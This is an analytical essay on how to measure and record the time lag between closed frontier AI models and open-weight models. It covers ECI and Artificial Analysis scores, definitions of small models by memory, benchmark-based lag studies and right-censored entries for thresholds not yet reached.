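This row depends on very small score differences. GPT-5, one of the scale's two anchors, scores exactly 150.00. If the threshold were "above 150" instead of "at least 150", the first closed model would be GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.21 and was released on 7 October 2025, and the lag would shrink to 195 days. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, 13 days before Kimi K2.6, missed the threshold by 0.06 points with a score of 149.94. Refits have moved other scores by far more than that, so another refit could easily put GLM-5.1 over the threshold and cut the lag to 243 days. The May table leaves GLM-5.1's access field blank, so a researcher would also have to confirm when its weights were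 released. The field is also blank for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max preview, which scored 150.16, but that model came out on the same day as Kimi K2.6 and can't change the date.

The untested models leave a wider range. On the closed side, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy dates from 10 July 2025. (The table calls it unreleased, although its entry refers to a web app.) On the open-weight side, DeepSeek published V3.2-Speciale, a variant of V3.2, on 1 December 2025. If either had reached 150, the dates would move:

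- shortest lag: 7 August to 1 December 2025, or 116 days
- longest lag: 10 July 2025 to 20 April 2026, or 284 days

Both ends of the range require large jumps. Grok 4 Heavy would have had to beat Grok 4 by 2.57 points, and Speciale to beat the standard V3.2 by 3.54. The main figure should stay at 256 days, with the range beside it. Under the strict rule, the row would have no end date, because Kimi K2.6's uncertainty range starts at 148.44. The row would then need the same treatment as the one for 155, a score no open-weight model in the table had reached.

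### What every row should record

A single number of days can't be checked or corrected later. The row needs the dates that went into it and the choices behind them, including the ones that turned out not to matter. For ECI 150 it could look like this:

| Field | Entry for ECI 150 |
|---|---|
| Threshold and data | ECI of at least 150, Epoch AI's table of May 2026 |
| Crossing rule | central estimate, no margin; previews and Pro versions included |
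| Closed model and score | GPT-5, 150.00 (fixed by the scale) |
| Closed dates | announced and generally available 7 August 2025; no restricted period recorded |
| Open-weight model and score | Kimi K2.6, 151.60 (range 148.44 to 159.28) |
| Open-weight dates | released 20 April 2026; service and weight-file dates to be confirmed separately |
| Licence | unrestricted, by Epoch AI's label |
| Near misses | GLM-5.1, 149.94, 7 April 2026; access to be confirmed |
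| Plausible untested models | Grok 4 Heavy (closed), DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (open-weight) |
| Lag | 256 days; 116 to 284 if the untested models crossed |
| Lag under the strict rule | no open-weight crossing in the table |
| Sources and last check | a source for each date, and the day someone last checked it |

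## Dating the first small open-weight model

A row for small models needs the same fields as the ECI 150 example, plus a size limit. A model that is small by one measure can still be far too large for a home computer.

### Four ways to define "small"

The total number of parameters is the easiest measure of a model's size to look up, but it is only a rough guide to memory use. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a German comparison page, defines small models as those with between 4 billion and 40 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B-A3B, released on 3 December 2026, also has an 11.5 GB lookup table that isn't included in the "35B". According to InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* (2026), the table can stay in main memory or on a disk while the rest of the model fits on a 24 GB graphics card and produces about 127 tokens (words or parts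 of words) a second. Forcing the table onto the card makes the model 60 times slower.

The "A3B" in the name means that the model uses about 3 billion active parameters per token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, which makes it fast. Sagrista's *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* describes running two earlier Qwen models with only part of each on the graphics card. The one with 3 billion active parameters produced 35 to 40 tokens a second, while the one that uses all 27 billion parameters for every token produced about 4.5.

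Active parameters don't determine whether a model fits, though. The next token may need different experts, so the computer has to store all of them. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives these sizes after compression:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 15 GB |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 19 GB |
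| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 63 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 80.8 GB |

Per token, gpt-oss-120B uses less than a fifth as many parameters as Qwen3.6 27B, but it takes up four times as much memory.

Memory after compression is a more direct measure. Compression here means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and so less precisely. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the weights alone take up:

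- at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, 32 billion × 2 = 64 GB
- at 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, 32 billion × 0.5 = 16 GB

Real 4-bit files are slightly larger. Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter, which comes to 17.3 GB. It adds about 7.1 GB for a cache of intermediate results covering 8,000 tokens of text, and 2.1 GB for the software. The total of 26.5 GB is too much for Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090 but fits on the newer 32 GB RTX 5090. Longer texts need a bigger cache. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and at that length, by Epoch AI's figures, the RTX 5090 can hold a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

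A model can also run on a card too small to hold it. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) split a 32-billion-parameter model, about 21 GB after compression, between a 12 GB card and the computer's main processor. The model ran slowly but gave the same answers. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a 748-billion-parameter model running on one RTX 4090 with a large amount of main memory. If set-ups like this count, "runs on one card" excludes very few models.

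The price of the machine is the most direct measure of who can afford to run a model. The RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 at the time of Epoch AI's study. But prices change, and some machines have more memory than others for the same price. The Hugging Face article uses the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose 128 GB of memory can hold DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model far too big for any consumer graphics card.

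The best limit for dating a crossing is a fixed amount of memory with stated conditions, such as "all weights on one 24 GB card, at 4 bits per parameter, with room for 8,000 tokens". It is easy to check and also suits forecasts, such as when a model as good as Claude Fable 5 will run in 16 GB. Ideally, the score should also come from the compressed model. Artificial Analysis tests full-precision versions, and the Hugging Face article estimates that 4-bit compression typically lowers scores on its index by one to three points. Qwen3.6 27B scores 46 at full precision, so the 4-bit version that fits on a home card could score below a threshold of 45.

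### Epoch AI's 2025 study

Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published the main study of this lag in August 2025. They limited small models to 28 billion parameters for the period when the RTX 4090 was the best consumer graphics card, and to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. For each of four measures, they fitted one straight line to the best small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, then averaged the time gap between the lines.

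| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | users' votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

The index included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so the three shorter lags are not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LMArena is consistent with that, although users' votes have their own biases. Small models' LMArena scores were also rising faster than the frontier's, at 125 points a year compared with 80.

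These figures measure the distance between trend lines, but the study's data can also be used to date when models first reached a given score. The first closed model in the data to score 60% on GPQA Diamond was OpenAI's o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. If "small" means at most 40 billion parameters, the first small model to do so was the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs and released with R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-mini. If the limit is 28 billion, it was LG's EXAONE Deep 7.8B on 19 March, which makes the lag 188 days, or 58 days longer.

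Epoch AI's study ties its limit to the best card on sale, which rises whenever Nvidia adds memory, so part of the catching-up it measures comes from hardware. Keeping the memory fixed removes most of that effect. The best MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory throughout the two years to May 2026. Over that time, according to Hugging Face, the best open-weight model it could run went from 10 to 47 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. The model that scored 47, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only because a volunteer compressed most of it to about 2 bits per parameter. But Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and needs only 15 GB, so most of the gain didn't depend on extreme compression or a large memory.

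Two other choices in the study probably affect the result. It left out some potentially important small models because nobody had published scores for them, which can only make the date when a small model first reached a given level of performance look later than it was. It also required all the weights to fit on the card, which counts against mixture-of-experts models. Epoch AI expects that allowing slower set-ups or stronger compression would shorten the lag modestly.

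### What 2026 data add

Epoch AI's list of open-model research had no new edition of the study by late November 2026, but the ECI allows a rough check. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* scores Alibaba's hosted version of a small open-weight model, released on 25 February 2026, at 144. In Epoch AI's list of frontier models, o1 is below that score at 142.67, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is above it at 144.63. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 25 March 2025, 11 months before the Qwen model.

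The 11-month figure doesn't meet two of the rules set out earlier, because the scores may come from different refits of the index and the score of 144 is rounded and could have been 143.6. Another small model may also have reached the level sooner, which would shorten the lag. Still, 11 months is in line with the longer estimates from 2025 and doesn't suggest that the lag has fallen sharply.

Other comparisons use a particular closed model as the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on its index, level with GPT-5 at medium reasoning. GPT-5 was then eight months old. The lag could be longer if measured from the first closed model to score 42, which may not have been GPT-5 at medium.

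The match was also uneven across tests. Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort by 55 to 46 on Artificial Analysis's index of agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises invented answers, the 27B model scored −42 against GPT-5's −10. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.5 397B scored −30. Artificial Analysis attributes much of the gap to size, because a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts. This may matter less when a small model can search the web than when it runs offline.

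By August the overall scores were closer still. The small model Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026).

### Small models on multi-step work

Two 2026 studies tested small models on multi-step tasks. In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 16 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-5, on 30 tasks in six tiers of difficulty. The models used eight simulated tools for jobs such as searching records and submitting a decision. For each tier, they looked for the smallest model whose pass rate had a 95% confidence interval entirely at or above a target.

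| Tier | Smallest model at 60% | Smallest model at 80% | GPT-5's pass rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | Qwen3 0.6B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 80% (67–91) |
| One tool call | Qwen3 1.7B | Ministral 3 3B | 98% (93–100) |
| Two tools in sequence | Qwen3.5 2B | none | 82% (71–93) |
| Choosing a step based on a result | none | none | 51% (36–67) |
| Combining conflicting sources | none | none | 42% (29–58) |
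| Long plans with lasting constraints | none | none | 10% (2–18) |

GPT-5 didn't reach the targets with empty cells either, so the study has no closed-model date from which to measure a lag, and the empty cells aren't evidence of a long one. Newer closed models might reach those targets, but Karmakar and Chatterjee didn't test any.

The results for the easier tiers don't establish a lag either. Qwen3 14B passed the 80% target for single tool calls, and Alibaba released it on 29 April 2025, 100 days before GPT-5. An older closed model probably passed first, but none was tested, so there is no start date for the lag. The earliest open-weight model to pass also matters more than the smallest, and it may be several times larger while still within the size limit.

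*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) found a clearer gap. It tested whether eight models could reproduce the findings of 25 biomedical studies published between July and September 2026, after each model's training cutoff. The models had to find and download public data, analyse them and report a result, which usually had to fall within the original study's 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Class | Without data or tools | With data and tools |
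|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 50.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 40.0% | 94.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 26.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open-weight | 25.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | small open-weight | 24.0% | 56.0% |

Qwen3.8 27B guessed about as well as the large open-weight models without data, but it was 25 points behind GLM-5.3 when both had data and tools. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same Qwen model had come within a point of much larger ones. The test has only 25 tasks, and Qwen's pass rate had a standard deviation of 10.6 points across its three runs, but that variation doesn't easily explain so wide a gap.

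### Tested and failed, or never tested

When no small model has a passing score, it may be because the candidates failed or because nobody tested them. Only failures support a lower bound on the lag.

Suppose a closed model crosses a threshold on 1 March. Testers try every plausible small model released through September, and all of them fail. A stronger small model comes out on 1 October but is never tested. The lag is then at least 214 days, the time from 1 March to 1 October. Even if the last check is in December, the lower bound can't extend past 1 October, because the October model may have crossed the threshold when it was released. If an untested closed model had crossed before 1 March, the true lag would be longer than recorded, so the lower bound would still hold.

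Qwen3.8 27B, the only small model that Li and colleagues tested, belongs under "tested and failed" at a threshold of 80% on BioStudyBench. Nanbeige4.3-33B and the newer Qwen4 35B-A3B belong under "never tested". Nanbeige4.3-33B scored slightly higher than Qwen3.8 27B in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. A lower bound for small models as a class can run only until the release of the first untested model that could plausibly have passed. Older models that are much weaker than Qwen3.8 27B don't need to be tested, as long as the row states that someone ruled them out by judgement.

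A failed test also shows only that the model fails under the settings used. On one of AgentFloor's long-planning tasks, Ministral 3 8B failed all five attempts because it wrote out its answer without calling the tool that submits it. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added an instruction that it must use that tool, it passed all five. The same instruction made no difference for the four other models they tested, including GPT-5. The entry for a failed test therefore has to include the prompt along with the other settings.

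## How far behind open-weight models are on general ability

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December, although its score had not changed. Both figures are correct. Other recent estimates for general ability run up to ten months. Some of that spread reflects real differences between tests, but much of it comes from using one name for several quantities.

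### Four ways to state the gap

Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate across the company's tests. It therefore works on the same principle as the ECI and, unlike the company's Intelligence Index, allows comparisons over several years. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the backward-looking lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights.

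The backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it is longer today than when the current open-weight leader was released. Suppose a new leader appears every 60 days and each one is 90 days behind on arrival. The lag then climbs from 90 days to 150 before it drops, and its average over all days is 120. A study that averages over days will therefore report a longer lag than one that looks only at release dates, even if both use the same scores.

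Some comparisons give the gap in points instead. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In early 2025 Epoch AI reported that o1 beat Phi-4, then the best downloadable model in its tests, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Converting these gaps into time requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and a point on the Progress Index doesn't equal a point on the ECI.

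None of these figures is a forecast of when an open-weight model will score 368. That delay is the forward-looking lag, and it can differ from the backward-looking one even on the same chart. If the gap is *G* points, the closed frontier rises by *c* points a year and the open-weight frontier by *o* points a year, then:

- backward-looking lag = *G* / *c*
- forward-looking lag = *G* / *o*

If the closed frontier is 8 points ahead and rises by 14 points a year while the open-weight frontier rises by 10, the backward-looking lag is 6.9 months and the forward-looking lag is 9.6 months. The two lags are equal only if both frontiers rise at the same rate.

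*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimated from ECI trend lines that Chinese models were 6.1 months behind US ones in July. But it projected that they would need 11 months to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The comparison is between countries, although the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, was also open-weight. The projection also depends on an estimated score of about 161 for Mythos Preview, because Epoch AI had not published one. Forward-looking lags like the 11-month projection estimate how long a closed model's lead will last, but most published figures are backward-looking.

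### Llama 3.1 405B: 71 days or 16 months

Citing Epoch AI's 2024 study, TIME reported a lag of 16 months, while Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind. Both results could be correct.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B 497 days later, on 23 July 2024. In the scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025, Llama has 128.05 points and the original GPT-4 has about 126. A lag measured from a closed model that matched Llama's score therefore starts later than GPT-4's release. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which has 128.42 points, on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Llama's release.

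Epoch AI's October study uses a third rule, which treats two models as equal if the difference between their scores isn't statistically significant. By this rule, Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so there was no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The rule also shortens the lag in reaching GPT-4's level to about 14 months, because DeepSeek-V2's 125 points count as a tie with GPT-4's 126.

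The 16-month figure better measures how long it took before anyone could download a model with GPT-4's abilities. A different test, WeirdML, supports it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that more than a year passed before Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4's performance on that test. For a company choosing between Llama and a closed model in July 2024, the 71-day figure is more useful because it measures how dated the free option was.

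### Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison

An October 2025 Epoch AI study by Luke Emberson compared the best closed and open-weight models on the ECI since January 2023. Across all the scores that both groups had reached, open-weight models reached each score an average of 3.5 months later, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At any given time, they trailed by an average of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

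For the follow-up in May 2026, Jack Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the whole index each time. If the open-weight model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, they counted it as having caught up. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months by this rule. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate raises the average to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

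The scores for 1 March 2026 show the reason for those two months. The best open-weight model that day was Kimi K2.5, with 148.22 points. The first closed model to score higher was GPT-5, with 150.00, released 206 days earlier, on 7 August 2025. But their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. K2.5 counts as tied with GPT-5 and the slightly stronger GPT-5 Pro if it outscored each of them in at least 5% of the resamples. If it did, and if Gemini 3 Pro (153.45 points, released by Google on 18 November) was significantly better than K2.5, the lag on 1 March falls from 206 days to 103.

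A win in 5% of resamples is a lenient standard, since the closed model can be ahead in the other 95%. It is useful for finding how far back the data show a clear lead for closed models. Six months is a better estimate of how long open-weight models took to become about as good. This is roughly consistent with the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, at which an 8-point rise takes almost seven months.

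Epoch AI describes the 2026 lag as slightly larger than the earlier one. But the increase from 3.5 months to four is well within the October study's interval, and the two studies averaged differently, one over scores and the other over days. The October study also lacked scores for several new open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, which made the gap at the end of its period look too large.

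On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This differs from the open-weight lag because the comparison excludes Llama, which was the leading open-weight family for part of the period, and includes closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max.

### A clock for every threshold on 17 benchmarks

*How far behind are open models* compares models on 17 separate benchmarks rather than a composite score, with thresholds at every 5% on most of them. For each threshold, it measures the time from when the first closed model crosses it to when the first open-weight model does. This produced about 110 data points. In the recent ones, open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

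Because one release can stop several clocks, the method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's. In this invented case, three closed models cross three thresholds in turn, and an open-weight model then jumps from 38% to 50%:

| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Data point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 January | 1 August | 7 months |
| 45% | 1 March | 1 August | 5 months |
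| 50% | 1 May | 1 August | 3 months |

Raschka's method would put the new model three months behind, while the three clocks average five months for the same releases. The average is higher because the clocks also count how long users had been waiting for open-weight models to reach the lower scores. This is why Kimi K2.5 has a data point of about ten months. When a reader found that figure odd, the study's researchers explained that the model itself was less than ten months behind, but had closed a gap that had been open that long.

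The study excludes many possible data points. No benchmark has tested every model, so for each threshold someone had to judge whether the first model recorded as crossing it could plausibly have been the first to do so. The study excludes a threshold if a major untested model would probably have changed the lag a lot. If the same pair of models came first at several thresholds of one benchmark, it counts only one of them. Thresholds that no open-weight model had crossed provide no data point, which can bias an average of lags. To keep the current estimate comparable with earlier ones, the study dates each lag by the open-weight release that ended it.

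Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and its reasons are published with the code. The authors overruled it in several cases, each time to accept a data point it had rejected. Readers can therefore check the selection, though other reasonable people could have accepted a different set.

### Why private benchmarks show a longer lag

The most obvious explanation is that leaked questions and training on similar tasks raise open-weight models' public scores more than closed models'. If this accounts for the whole difference, the private figure is closer to the true lag, and the public figure is only about half of it. The study suggests, in what it labels speculation, that the lag on real work is longer still, because large closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models.

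But several problems could make the private lag too long:

- Testers don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer's own service, so they often use other hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Bugs at these companies can make a model perform slightly worse than it should. The people who run WeirdML, METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's FrontierMath all use such hosts.
- OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and has access to most of its problems. If that helped its models, they crossed the thresholds too early and started the clocks too soon.
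- ARC-AGI's "semi-private" questions pass through the closed developers' own services during testing, while open-weight models receive them through third parties. Any leak would again favour the closed models.
- Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances of a lucky first crossing.

The public group has a flaw with the opposite effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, every first crossing by an open-weight model comes from five results that the authors added by hand from public or self-reported sources. Developers usually report scores from favourable settings, so these lags may be too short.

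The two groups also contain different kinds of tasks. All three benchmarks the study classes as reasoning tests are private, so the longer lag might partly reflect a weakness in reasoning. To separate these explanations, a tester could write new private questions closely modelled on a public test and run each open-weight model's original weights on their own machines. If the lag then fell towards 4 to 6 months, hosting or the choice of tasks would be the more likely cause, but if it stayed near 8 to 10 months, the more likely cause would be training for the public tests.

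Results from newer tests fall between the two groups. Epoch AI found open-weight models about 7 months behind in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of partly built IKEA furniture, and Barry reports a similar lag for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both results cover narrower skills than general ability, but they suggest that six or seven months is a realistic lag for skills that developers have had less time to train models on.

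Benchmark scores can also overstate the ability of closed models. Interconnects notes that Gemini 3 had "incredible benchmarks" but played almost no part in the agent tools people were building. A correction for training on tests should therefore apply to both closed and open-weight models, even if open-weight models need a larger one.

### How the index and the trend line change the answer

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* measured Kimi K3 in several ways within days of its launch:

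| Index | Between the nearest US models | By fitted trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI (preliminary score) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The middle column gives a range because no US model had exactly K3's score. On the ECI, K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The lag is longer if counted from the weaker model. Raschka's rule is to always count from the stronger one. The figures measure the lag to K3's launch as a service on 16 July, and the lag to the release of its weights is 11 days longer.

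Trend lines depend less on individual releases, but they also smooth out real jumps. If K3 was an unusually good model, the line for Chinese models doesn't yet reflect it, and the 6.1-month estimate is too long. The trend line gives the better estimate if K3's result was luck.

The choice of index matters more than the smoothing. By the article's count, the Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and K3 is especially good at coding. On FrontierMath, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3's Intelligence Index score converts to a predicted 158.3 points on the ECI scale, but its benchmark results produced a preliminary 155.5. At 14 points a year, that 2.8-point difference equals about two and a half months.

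Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It found that horizons double every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. In 4.4 months, closed models' horizons grow by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can at the same time. If both doubling times held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

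The evidence for that prospect is thin, because METR has tested few open-weight models. According to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models*, the latest Chinese model in METR's data was a Kimi K2 version from November 2025, whose horizon of 58 minutes was on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so comparing the two models directly gives a lag of more than eight months, nearly twice Mozilla's estimate from METR's tests.

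### Closed models that the public can't use

All these studies use models with public scores to date when closed models reached a given ability. Epoch AI warns that closed developers don't always release their best models, so its estimate of the lag understates how far open-weight models are behind what those companies can do. Raschka makes the same point.

Counting limited releases could add 63 days to Amazon Ergo's lag behind the frontier. Ergo became the best US open-weight model when Amazon released its weights on 1 December 2026. It scored 323 on the Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, on 9 June. But Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score is about the same as Fable 5's. If Mythos Preview would also have scored at least 323 on the Progress Index, Ergo reached that level 238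 days after those organisations had access to it.

Lags are even longer when counted from the end of training. Cloutier and colleagues state that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 114 days after finishing Mythos, assuming that it finished Mythos in mid-February. If closed developers now release finished models sooner than OpenAI released GPT-4, the lag between finished models has fallen by more than the lag between releases, but two cases are too few to establish that they do.

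### Whether the lag is shrinking, growing or flat

The evidence for a shrinking lag comes mainly from Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applied version 4.1 of the index to both older and newer models and found a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, but about 2 to 3.5 months for the leading open-weight models of 2026. Cloutier and colleagues also find that open-weight models catch up about twice as fast in each new era, but their study used different tests for each era.

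The 9.8-month figure looks doubtful because it depends on treating DeepSeek-V3 as level with Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, DeepSeek-V3 scored 132.34, well above Claude 3 Opus (126.79) and also above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00), the best closed model until 12 September 2024. By those scores, DeepSeek-V3 was only 105 days behind. Version 4.1 uses tests hard enough for 2026 models, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* itself warns that the order of the oldest models on that version is noisy.

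In June 2026, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) extended the lag's downward trend on the Intelligence Index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not trust the result and repeated the calculation for 18 separate Artificial Analysis benchmarks, where the average lag was almost flat at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index.

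The main evidence for a growing lag comes from a study of 17 benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. The two groups share no tests, so their agreement gives the finding some support. But a trend measured from the lowest point on record is likely to go up. The study that finds a shrinking lag puts the peak at DeepSeek-V3, which was released just 25 days before R1.

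Individual developers' trends on the ECI also suggest a growing lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. But OpenAI's were rising by only 14, so the lag may be growing only relative to Anthropic, not to closed models in general.

Raschka's figures for major releases show no clear direction:

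| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |

The last three rows alone would suggest that the lag is shrinking rapidly, but that trend disappears when the first row is included. Other evidence also fits a flat lag. Epoch AI's two averages differ by less than their uncertainty, and *On Kimi K3* notes that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Measurements taken soon after a big release can give a different impression. Mozilla reported a gap of only five ECI points on 1 September 2026, five weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights, and added that the gap "resets every release cycle".

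The composite scores are best read as showing a flat lag of roughly three to six months, depending on the rule. The lag on private benchmarks may have grown since early 2025, but this needs confirmation from tests without the hosting and access problems. Even keeping the lag flat is an achievement for open-weight developers. Interconnects observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far greater resources and that many people expected their lead to grow. It suggests one possible reason why it hasn't, which is that each further gain in performance takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so a large advantage in resources produces only a modest lead.

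Even with a constant lag in months, faster progress has widened the gap in points. Epoch AI found that frontier progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a model five months behind is about 6 points short of the frontier. At the earlier rate, it would have been about 3 points short.

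## How to record a threshold that no open-weight model has reached

In Epoch AI's scores of May 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, was more than three points short of ECI 155. Two closed models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had passed that score on 5 February. The lag had therefore lasted 112 days by 28 May, and its final length was still unknown, so the correct entry is "more than 112 days, checked 28 May 2026".

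### What right-censoring means

Statisticians call such a lag right-censored because it has begun but not ended when the data are collected. Right-censoring is common in medicine. *Accounting for Heavy Censoring in Evaluating the Risk Stratification Abilities* (Grosser, Foes and colleagues, 2026) compares four models that predict when carriers of the Huntington disease gene will be diagnosed. In the largest cohort listed, 88% of 5,173 people had no diagnosis when last examined.

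Their notation works for thresholds too. Let *T* be the true lag and *U* the time from the closed crossing to the last check. The researcher records two values:

- *W* = min(*T*, *U*), the time observed so far
- *Δ* = 1 if *T* ≤ *U*, meaning that the lag has ended, and 0 if it hasn't

For ECI 155 in May, *W* is 112 days and *Δ* is 0, meaning no open-weight model had reached the threshold yet. If *Δ* is left out, a reader could mistake the 112 days for a completed lag.

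Three other problems look similar but need different entries.

DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April, but the May table lists it without a score because Epoch AI scores a model only once it has results on at least four benchmarks. Readers of the table therefore couldn't tell whether V4-Pro had already ended the lag. Strictly, the lower bound should have stopped at V4-Pro's release, after 78 days, unless someone could rule the model out by judgement. Epoch AI later gave V4-Pro a score of 149.73, which was below the threshold, so the full 112 days was a valid lower bound. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a chart of ECI lags, handles a similar case well by stating that GLM-5.2 has no score yet and will be added when it does.

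A crossing is **interval-censored** when it has happened but only a range of dates is known, as at ECI 150. *TACIT-SWITCH* (Lei and Huang, 2026) addresses the same problem in studying at which step a cheap AI model should hand a task to a stronger one. If a reviewer thinks any step from 6 to 8 would do, the paper records the whole range, because training on step 7 alone would treat an uncertain judgement as exact.

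A **right-truncated** dataset contains only the lags that have ended. ECI 155 wouldn't appear in it, and a reader couldn't tell how many other thresholds were left out. It is easy to truncate a dataset by accident, for instance by listing open-weight releases and looking up which closed model each one matched. It is safer to add a row on the day a closed model crosses a threshold, whether or not an open-weight model ever follows.

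### How the entry for ECI 155 changed

An open-weight model has probably crossed 155 since May, but both ends of the lag are less certain than the original entry suggests.

| Source of the scores | First closed crossing | Best open-weight model | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.60 | more than 112 days, checked 28 May |
| Epoch AI, mid-2026 | 5 February 2026 | GLM-5.2, 152.72 | more than 131 days, as of 16 June |
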